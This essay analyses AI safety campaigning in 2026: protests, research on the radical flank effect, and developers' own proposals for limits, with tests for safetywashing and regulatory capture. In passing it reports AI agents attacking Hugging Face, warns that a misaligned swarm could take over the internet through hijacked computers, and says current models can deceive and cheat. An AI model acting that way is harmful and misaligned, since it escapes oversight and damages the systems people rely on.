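- **February, London.** PauseAI and a new group, Pull the Plug, marched past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* gives an estimate of 300 people at the peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the day.
- **July, San Francisco.** More than 200 people joined Stop the AI Race to demand an international halt to training more powerful models, including in China. Existing systems could stay in use, as Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* explains.
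- **August, Washington.** Police arrested 13 students after a two-hour occupation of OpenAI's office there (Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*).
- **September, San Francisco.** Dozens marched from OpenAI to Anthropic and then to City Hall, where they asked the mayor to declare a local AI emergency. They also urged employees to quit, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026).
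- **October, several US cities.** Protesters asked Congress for regulation and a freeze on rapid AI development (KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026)).
- **November, San Francisco and London.** About 150 people outside OpenAI called for a treaty between the United States and China, days before the two presidents met, and the organisers had announced rallies in about 20 cities. In London, hundreds marched with PauseAI's British branch, as Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports.

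These protests drew small crowds. London's had grown from a few dozen people in the summer of 2025, but San Francisco's November rally was smaller than its July march. More employees of frontier developers signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter than attended any of these protests. The marches may still have helped keep the subject in the news.

### The case for public pressure

In 2023, soon after ChatGPT made it respectable to discuss AI risk in public, supporters of mass campaigning argued that an extra organiser might achieve more than an extra researcher, because many safety researchers already worked inside developers, think tanks and governments, while hardly anyone was organising voters. Organising also needs different skills, so campaigners could recruit people who would never have done technical work. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest, concluded in 2025 that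 most advocacy on AI was still aimed at insiders.

This argument needs evidence that campaigning works, because an approach may be neglected for good reason. Supporters point to votes for women, US alcohol prohibition and the campaign against drunk driving. Miller prefers the British campaign against slavery, which won over the public quickly and overcame an industry deeply embedded in the economy. But activists tend to remember the movements that won. Even the British abolitionists took 20 years to end the slave trade and about three more decades to abolish slavery, which is too slow for anyone who expects superintelligence soon.

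Supporters also thought that the public needs a demand it can understand. "Align AI" takes a long explanation and "regulate AI" could mean almost anything, but most people have a rough idea of what a pause is. Campaigners accept that the slogan leaves out who must act and how anyone would check compliance. In their view, voters should say what a law has to achieve, while legislators and experts work out the text. A pause also requires developers to show that a system is safe before they build it.

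Finally, public pressure can make it easier for officials to act. A minister who wants strict testing faces well-funded opposition. In August 2025, for example, investors and an OpenAI founder backed a network of American political committees with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI. Visible public concern gives the minister an answer to colleagues who fear offending the industry. It could also help outside evaluators, because a company that the public distrusts has more reason to give them access. Policies that insiders win without public attention can also be reversed with little public objection. President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and the European Union has postponed parts of its AI Act.

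### Objections, and how campaigners reply

#### Poor proposals

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in September 2025 that a mass movement would probably "muddy the policy conversation through untractable or misguided proposals". Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, told Transformer that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would fill up with passionate people who misunderstood the problem. He cited arguments about data centres' water use as an example.

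The London march in February gives this some support. Several protesters thought AI was mostly good for frivolous things such as making memes, and one musician wanted a licensing scheme that would permit only legitimate uses. Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies with legal power to decide how AI develops. These positions are defensible, but they have little to do with losing control of a superintelligent system.

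Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI's American branch, says it welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they accept the group's solutions. This lets PauseAI control its own demands, but not how politicians respond to the protesters' anger. A legislator could ban a data centre in one county, which would please many protesters even though the data centre would just be built elsewhere.

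Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thinks experts underestimate how well the public can understand complicated subjects. She gives more weight to the fear that campaigning will make AI a partisan issue. De Simone wants to avoid that "at all costs" and stresses the need to appeal to both American parties. Other campaigners reply that AI will become political whatever they do, and that if safety advocates stay out, companies and politicians will shape public opinion.

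#### Damage by association

Leicht also thinks that a popular movement risks associating reasonable organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters". In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from someone linked to Stop AI. Stop AI said that a senior member had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted another member who had stopped him from trying to buy weapons. The group denounced him and said it had warned the authorities and AI companies. PauseAI's American branch condemned violence and said it had not worked with Stop AI since Stop AI was founded, though Transformer notes that PauseAI had organised a protest with the same man the year before.

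Expert organisations seem to worry about this. Earlier in 2025, the Center for AI Safety hired a podcast host to lead its public engagement, then quickly parted ways with him after it emerged that he had called burning down AI laboratories the "proper reaction" to the risks.

In 2023, a researcher who disclosed that he worked at OpenAI feared that if the safety field came to resemble environmentalism, it would drive away the machine-learning researchers it most needed. Some environmentalists have opposed nuclear power, and he thought AI activists might similarly attack useful technical work as safetywashing. Someone replied that environmental campaigning had also helped move enormous sums into clean energy, and that technical research might progress too slowly without political help. Neither comparison is much evidence about AI, because each relies on selected parts of environmentalism's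 history.

#### Looking safe instead of being safe

The objection that seems hardest to answer came from a contributor to the 2023 debate over a pause, who favoured a conditional pause. He expected companies under public pressure to do whatever looked good to the public. Because the best alignment research is technical and hard to explain, a company might move its money from it to public relations and compliance. Governments could make the same mistake. He compared this to replacing plastic bags with paper ones, which looks green but may not help much. In a worse case, the public might turn against one training method and push developers towards a more dangerous one.

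The embedded-evaluator pledges of September 2026 fit this worry fairly well. The companies made them four days after Coxon's resignation, when public attention was intense, and were less generous in the negotiations that followed. But METR's agreement with Anthropic suggests that pressure produced some real access as well as attractive promises.

Campaigners can also reply that companies already care about appearances, and that without public pressure they mostly need to impress investors and customers. The objection is strongest against campaigns with vague demands, which are also the easiest to explain to a crowd. A company can satisfy a demand to "take safety seriously" by publishing a new web page, but it would find it much harder to fake an audit by someone who can publish the results, or a pause that inspectors can verify.

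### The radical flank effect

Some campaigners predict the opposite of what Leicht does, that protesters will make experts look more reasonable. They point to animal welfare, where one organisation can praise a meat company for investing in alternatives while another campaigns against the company. The radical flank effect is the increase or decrease in support for a movement's moderate wing caused by its radical wing.

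The sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term, studied donations to seven large American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970 and found that radical action had helped the moderates (Waging Nonviolence, 2022). But it is hard to separate cause from effect in historical evidence. For instance, radicals may turn to extreme tactics because moderates are already gaining support.

#### Radical aims and radical tactics

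An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning people to read about different groups. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. Each participant read about two invented organisations. The first differed between participants, and the second, a moderate one, was the same for everyone.

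The first organisation's aims were either moderate or radical. In the climate experiment, it wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, or to end all use of them within one. Its tactics also varied. Its members either held peaceful marches and classes, or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Participants then rated their support for the moderate organisation. The two experiments used different scales:

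| First organisation | Support for the moderate animal rights group | Support for the moderate climate group |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate aims, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate aims, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical aims, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical aims, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised average support for the moderates in both experiments, by about a seventh of a standard deviation. Participants seem to have judged the moderates by contrast with the radicals, since they rated the same description of them as less radical after reading about stone-throwers. Radical aims had no reliable effect on support in either experiment.

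The benefit was also smaller when the first organisation had radical aims as well as radical tactics. In the animal rights experiment it almost vanished (5.12 against 5.17). This difference could be due to chance, but the bottom row may be the closest match for a group like Stop AI, which combines radical aims with disruptive tactics.

In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group that used them by 0.95 points, about four times the moderates' gain, and radical aims cut it by 1.93 points. Support for the wider cause didn't change.

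The design probably favoured a positive result, as Simpson and colleagues acknowledge, because participants read about the two organisations within minutes of each other. In ordinary life, someone might hear about a blockade in March and a research institute in June, and vaguely remember the same people being behind both. Opponents would also encourage that confusion. Since every participant read about two organisations, the experiments can't show whether moderates do better with a radical wing than with no other group.

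#### Evidence from real protests

Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect outside the laboratory in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain around a disruptive campaign by Just Stop Oil, a group that blocked roads to demand an end to new oil and gas projects. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation, and identified with it more. *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* reports p-values of 0.004 and 0.007, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But nobody assigned people to hear about the protest, so those who followed the news closely that month may have warmed to Friends of the Earth for other reasons. In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s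 civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) also judge the effect to be very small.

A much larger experiment found no such benefit. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, tested how 8,001 people representative of the French public reacted to a peaceful march, an office occupation, a transport blockade and damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the group, willingness to join the climate movement and support for climate policies. A moderate group did not benefit from the contrast with more extreme ones.

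Of these results, the loss of support for policies is the most worrying for campaigners, but the evidence for it is mixed. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two experiments, with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, in which blockades and spray paint turned people against the activists but not the cause. In Germany, *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience* found that concern rose after real protests, with no significant backlash against confrontational ones. Overall, disruptive protesters can expect to become unpopular, their cause may or may not suffer, and any benefit to moderates is probably small.

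Disruption is much better at getting attention. Berglund and colleagues found that Just Stop Oil's small actions in April 2023 overshadowed a climate march in London that was at least a hundred times larger than the group's biggest protest. But newspapers mostly covered the group under civil unrest and crime, and mentioned tennis almost as often as climate change because protesters had interrupted Wimbledon.

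Just Stop Oil used radical tactics in support of a quite specific main demand, that the British government stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. Berglund and colleagues conclude that the group made politicians address the question of new licences. AI campaigners have rarely combined radical tactics with a narrow request. PauseAI mostly holds polite demonstrations in support of a sweeping demand.

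### What this means for AI

Campaigners often say that calling for a ban makes audits or licensing look moderate. The experiments by Simpson and colleagues give this claim little support, because radical aims alone didn't help the moderate group. But they don't refute it, since they measured support for organisations on a single day, while the claim is about which policies seem acceptable after years of argument. The aims of PauseAI and MIRI may therefore help moderate researchers less than the two groups' supporters hope, but there is also little sign that those aims do harm.

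Stop AI's blockades are closer to the tactics that had an effect, though far milder than stone-throwing. Even on the most favourable results, a group that used such tactics would lose much of its own support while helping others only slightly. The results don't justify violence, because they come from people who read a few paragraphs about invented activists, and Rogers warns that real violence can "bring the whole movement down".

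AI differs from climate change in ways that could push the effect in either direction. The German study found that protests raised concern most before the public was widely aware of the problem, which might favour AI campaigners now. But voters who know little about the field may not distinguish a METR evaluator from a protester chained to OpenAI's door. Stop AI's attacks on safety researchers could make that distinction clearer.

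No published experiment appears to have tested the radical flank effect on AI. Reliably detecting an effect as small as the one Simpson and colleagues found would take about 800 participants per version. The public may also be the wrong audience to test, since evaluators and advisers depend more on the trust of managers and officials. If a blockade made managers and officials slightly more suspicious of anyone who talks about extinction, a small rise in public support would do little to make up for it. But evaluators could gain from a blockade the public disliked if it made managers and officials keener to be seen working with reasonable critics.

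## When developers themselves call for limits

For most of the time since 2023, people who wanted limits on AI had to press developers to accept them. In 2026 the heads of several developers began asking for limits themselves, often in the same words. Outsiders have to judge how much this support is worth in a field where the companies already have much influence.

### What developers control

Evaluators depend on developers for access to models. OpenAI decided which weeks METR and Redwood Research could study after the Hugging Face attack, and later set different terms for each of its assessors. Developers also decide which measurements outsiders can see. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI published figures it described as competitively sensitive, showing its progress over time on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Outsiders could hardly have proposed a rule based on those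 figures before then.

The companies also hire people who might otherwise assess them. Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic in early 2025. He had co-founded Open Philanthropy, for years the largest funder of AI safety research. Joe Carlsmith, one of its senior researchers, announced the same move that November. Some effective altruists complained in 2025 that so many of their friends worked at Anthropic that the movement no longer scrutinised the company properly. One critic guessed that nine in ten safety researchers who joined a developer would end up adopting its values. Nobody has data on this, but a sceptic replied that quite a few people who took finance jobs to donate their pay seemed to have kept their values, and guessed that well over one in ten had. However, an AI company's plans may conflict with a safety researcher's views more directly than a bank's do.

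AI industry money also reaches researchers who never join a company. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were among the first backers of the Alignment Project, a research fund that Britain's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025, and OpenAI added $7.5 million in February 2026. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If much of that goes to AI safety, a fall in Anthropic's share price could reduce funding for research groups that have never dealt with the company.

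Money from the AI industry supports both sides of the debate over regulation. In November 2025, political committees financed by Greg Brockman of OpenAI and several investors chose as their first target Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Three months later, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation. A bill that a researcher helps draft may now become part of a contest between two companies.

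Developers can also draft the proposals that others debate, as Anthropic did with a framework for legislation in June 2026 and Amodei did with an outline of a possible law in November. A small nonprofit can comment on such a proposal within days but would need months to write an alternative.

### Three explanations for a company's support

After the warnings of September 2026, the Associated Press raised the question of what the companies had to gain, in Global News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). There are three main explanations, and each suggests something to look for:

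- **Safetywashing** means using safety work or safety language to look responsible without reducing the risk. A company that is only doing this should behave much like rivals that have said nothing, so the test is whether it accepts a cost that they don't.
- **Regulatory capture** is the shaping of rules by the regulated firms so that the rules serve those firms. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek out regulation for this reason. The test is whether the company also supports rules it did not write, especially ones that would hurt it.
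- **Sincere agreement** means that the company wants the limit for the reason it gives. The test is whether it keeps its promise when keeping it becomes expensive.

Developers can have more than one reason to call for limits. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, Baptists on moral grounds and bootleggers because the bans removed their legal competitors. A chief executive who calls for limits on AI can have both moral and commercial motives without noticing that they are combined.

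Judging developers' sincerity by what they give up can also mislead, because a sacrifice may benefit the developer. Amodei says that when someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. He presents this as a "Race to the Top" that improves the whole industry. But it also means that looking careful helps Anthropic hire, so a modest sacrifice is weak evidence of sincerity. A sacrifice far larger than any likely benefit would be better evidence.

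### What the companies proposed in 2026

| Date | Text | Main provisions | Who would enforce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic's framework | Safety tests with published summaries; an independent evaluator; protection of model weights; power to block or delay releases | The federal government, with fines linked to global revenue |
| 12 September | Amodei's first essay | Embedded evaluators; common standards and limits on pace among democracies; talks with authoritarian states | Companies at first, then governments |
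| 29 September | White House accord | Internal controls; a team to check them; an outside auditor; a board committee | Nobody |
| 30 November | Amodei's second essay | Risk assessments; testing and audits; embedded evaluators; limits on self-improvement; safety thresholds | The federal government |
| 30 November | Altman and Brockman's essay | Limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people; proof of safeguards at each new threshold | Not stated |

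#### The June framework

Anthropic's June proposal specified most precisely who would have to comply. According to Quartz, it covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but only if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The rules would address biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up its own development. State laws would stay in force unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous.

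In an accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. He thought transparency rules like California's were no longer enough.

#### The September essay

Three months later, Amodei went further and called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned swarm could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

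He still thought that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because nobody could have used the time well. Studying the alignment of those models would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so he believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His argument closely resembles the one some researchers made in 2023 for a conditional pause, and it has the same weakness, since the models worth studying are also dangerous. He wants at least an extra year, and the six-week training delay that Anthropic announced in November is about a ninth of that.

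#### The White House accord

Leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord with President Trump. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. The signatories promised to monitor their models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and to prevent them from hacking into systems in unintended ways.

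The accord's promise of outside review is weaker than it looks. Auditors would assess whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), so a company could pass with minimal controls if they worked as designed. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so two companies could both report a clean audit after quite different checks. The signatories agreed only that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later.

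#### The two essays of 30 November

Amodei's second essay addresses some questions the accord left open. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises his five principles. Developers would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and the government could block a model that failed independent tests. Outside evaluators would work inside each company. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, and could not advance until they met mandatory safety thresholds.

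Altman and Brockman are much less definite. They want shared standards that would let progress continue without penalising the more careful companies, and they suggest perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as the basis for capability thresholds. They call it their "closest approximation of model IQ". For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

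where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A model that always gives the right token a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it a one-in-five chance has a perplexity of 5. Lower is better.

A regulator would have to specify the measure carefully. Suppose two models give the same passage the same probability, with a natural logarithm of −500. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2, although they predict it equally well. Averaging over characters instead of tokens solves this. The training that turns a text predictor into an agent is a harder problem, because it can make a model far more capable of hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A threshold based mainly on perplexity could therefore miss the kind of change that worries people most.

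The two men want the first threshold crossed only if people can still monitor the model. They do not say where that threshold would be, who would enforce it, or whether they want a law. They also write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, but nobody could check that promise until it was nearly too late to prevent a loss of control.

### How the companies did on the tests

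#### Costs that rivals did not accept

Anthropic and OpenAI both held back training or releases in the autumn of 2026, which is some evidence that their calls for limits are not pure safetywashing. Elon Musk supported the September essay without committing himself to anything. He wrote "Dario is right" and proposed no policy, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, while Altman at least matched the pledge on evaluators.

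But Anthropic's willingness to act alone was limited. It adopted a 14-day waiting period for its own models while recommending 60 to 90 days for everyone, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That is about a sixth to a quarter of the delay it wants from a law. The gap is consistent with sincerity, because a long wait is a much greater disadvantage when rivals don't share it, but safetywashing could also produce it. Amodei also said that the training delay had freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in Anthropic's systems. A company would want that work done anyway, so Anthropic got some benefit from the delay.

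#### Rules they did not write

Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the EU's code of practice, which independent experts drafted. They differed more on California bills. Anthropic viewed SB 1047 more favorably than OpenAI did after legislators weakened it, and in 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but OpenAI did not.

Amodei's proposals for a federal law are the best evidence against capture. In passages that Zvi quotes, he writes that a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. A firm seeking protection would normally ask for a single national rule and immunity for anyone who follows it. His position on the states has also become stricter since June, when Anthropic would have let a sufficiently rigorous federal law replace state laws.

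Both companies support three bills to tighten export controls, including one that would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, according to The Business Times. This support is much weaker evidence of sincerity, because the bills would mostly hurt Chinese competitors and Nvidia. The bills also affect how China sees the call to slow down. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes China's state-run Global Times, which described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to "curb" Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

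#### Promises under pressure

AI developers have a poor record of keeping expensive promises. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, citing competition. OpenAI did not fulfill its 2023 promise of computing power for safety research, according to several people who knew about it.

According to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, The Washington Post later reported that the leading companies had kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slowdown. The releases look bad, but they broke no promise, because neither Amodei nor Altman had specified a speed. Amodei had written that pacing does not mean halting. Altman said much the same in a post quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, adding that progress would continue to be rapid.

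Their more specific promises will be easier to test. METR's researchers should be able to see whether Anthropic observes the 14-day wait. Altman says OpenAI now writes a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe, before each reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. An outside evaluator could check whether OpenAI wrote one, whether the argument was good, and whether the company ever cancelled a run because of it.

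### David Sacks's charge

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan obvious "regulatory capture", as VandeHei and Allen report. His argument can be set out in five steps, although he did not spell out all of them:

1. Audits, evaluators and risk assessments are mostly fixed costs.
2. Large developers can absorb these costs, especially if they sell a single family of models.
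3. The rules would also apply to small companies and to the many custom models that businesses now build.
4. Small companies would therefore fall behind or give up, and large ones would gain.
5. Amodei supports the rules because of this gain.

The first two steps are right. If compliance cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $100 million would spend 20%.

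The third step is much weaker, at least against the June framework. However powerful its model, the start-up would be exempt unless it spent more than $1 billion on research and development. For a company at the thresholds, the same $20 million would be 4% of revenue or 2% of research spending. A business that customised someone else's model would usually be exempt too, though a very large one might not be. Lawfare also notes that Amodei repeatedly asks legislators to spare smaller companies that are not working at the frontier. But the November essay is only an outline, and Congress could set lower thresholds than he wants.

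Exempting small companies addresses Sacks's objection but sacrifices some safety. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, particularly ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Anyone who shares that worry has to accept some of the burden Sacks describes or find rules that cost small developers less.

His fourth step is more plausible for the companies just behind the leaders. A well-funded newcomer with no product could come under the rules through its spending alone. Mandatory safety thresholds would also favour developers with large safety teams, such as Anthropic. But the waiting period, a two- or three-month ban on using each new model, would probably slow Anthropic more than a rival that relied less on its own AI. METR estimates that AI help has greatly sped up Anthropic's progress.

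The fifth step does not follow from the others, because a company can benefit from a rule and support it for another reason. Outside researchers also proposed similar rules well before Anthropic did. In 2023, *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, described a scheme in which a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause, other developers would pause related work, and all would resume only once safeguards were in place. SB 1047 would have required annual audits from 2026.

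This history shows that Amodei did not invent the rules to suit his company, though Anthropic may still have chosen the items on the researchers' list that were easiest for it to accept. The researchers were not entirely independent of the industry's money either, since Alaga and Schuett worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Open Philanthropy has supported. Sacks has spent his career investing in technology start-ups, but that doesn't make him wrong about fixed costs.

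### Anthropic as a listed company

Anthropic had already filed draft papers for a stock market listing with the financial regulator when Amodei published the first essay. Some readers dismissed the essay as marketing for the listing, according to Alberto, who chose to take it at face value. The company's shares began trading in November 2026, in the largest listing in history, less than two weeks before Amodei's second essay.

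There are good reasons to be suspicious when developers call for limits. Alarming warnings can also serve as advertising, as critics of the pause letter argued, and the audience now includes investors. Warning of the danger may protect the company if shareholders later sue over an accident. Anthropic now has outside shareholders who may object to long delays, and its share price fell below the $83 offer price in the week before the essay.

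But a listing also makes some claims more believable, because Anthropic now takes a legal risk if it invents or exaggerates a delay. Amodei asked Congress to create a power to block his own products while new shareholders were deciding whether to keep their shares, which would be odd if he cared only about the share price.

Analysts could compare what Anthropic tells different audiences. If it described the same delay as a major sacrifice in Washington and as trivial in its financial reports, at least one description would be misleading. The first quarterly reports should also show whether it is moving money into safety or just rescheduling work.

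### When critics and companies use the same words

Anthropic used to distance itself more from the most alarmed critics. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and that they had sounded quasi-religious and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. Zvi objected in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that this made Amodei look like a reasonable moderate while discouraging anyone from speaking more plainly about the danger. By September, Amodei was calling for a slowdown himself.

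This change helped critics a great deal. Legislators who want binding rules can now cite the people who build the systems, and their opponents can no longer claim that only outsiders are worried. No open letter had got the heads of rival developers to agree in public, within hours, that AI should advance at a more careful pace.

They also lost some control over what the words mean, because the companies now help decide that. In their July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, employees called for tools that would make it possible to control the speed of AI development. Amodei linked to the letter in September and used "pacing" to mean slower improvement, and Altman then stressed how rapid progress would remain. The meaning of "employee-like access" changed in a similar way once OpenAI's lawyers had to put it into contracts. Critics who repeat these phrases may sound like supporters of the companies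 and can expect to hear Sacks's charge as well, while those who ask for more may look extreme beside a chief executive who already seems to have conceded the point.

Vague appeals are the easiest for companies to adopt, because any company can say that it takes safety seriously or favours pacing. A company can't adopt a call for a ban without giving up its main project, so people who want a ban have kept a distinct position. When Amodei's second essay came out, Representative Greg Casar replied, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," and promoted the bill he and Senator Bernie Sanders have written to outlaw superintelligence permanently. Critics with precise requests can also distinguish themselves from the companies by pointing to the difference between 14 days and 60, or between controls that work as intended and controls that are good enough.

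### What the companies left out

Several well-known requests do not appear among Amodei's five principles or OpenAI's two:

| Request | Who made it | Where the companies stood in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Signatories of the 2025 superintelligence statement | Amodei rejected a pause; OpenAI accepted limits that could rise over time |
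| Promise to pause even if rivals continue | The AI Safety Index, addressing Anthropic | Anthropic had not restored its pledge |
| Protect good-faith testers whom the company did not invite | Signatories of the 2024 safe harbour letter | Not among the principles |
| Protect staff who warn the public | Signatories of the 2024 Right to Warn letter | Not among the principles |
| Address exploited workers and the taking of people's data | Timnit Gebru and her co-authors | Not among the principles |

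The first two omissions are easy to explain without bad faith. Amodei thinks a pause would be harmful, and the companies have said that acting alone would let less careful rivals take the lead. The last omission may reflect the old division between safety and ethics researchers as much as it reflects the companies' interests.

The missing protections for testers and staff are harder to explain, because they would not slow development or help China, and would cost very little. But they would let people whom the companies do not choose raise concerns. Embedded evaluators work on agreed terms, while an uninvited tester or a worried employee can find a problem at any time. Legislators could add both protections to a federal bill and see whether Anthropic and OpenAI still supported it.
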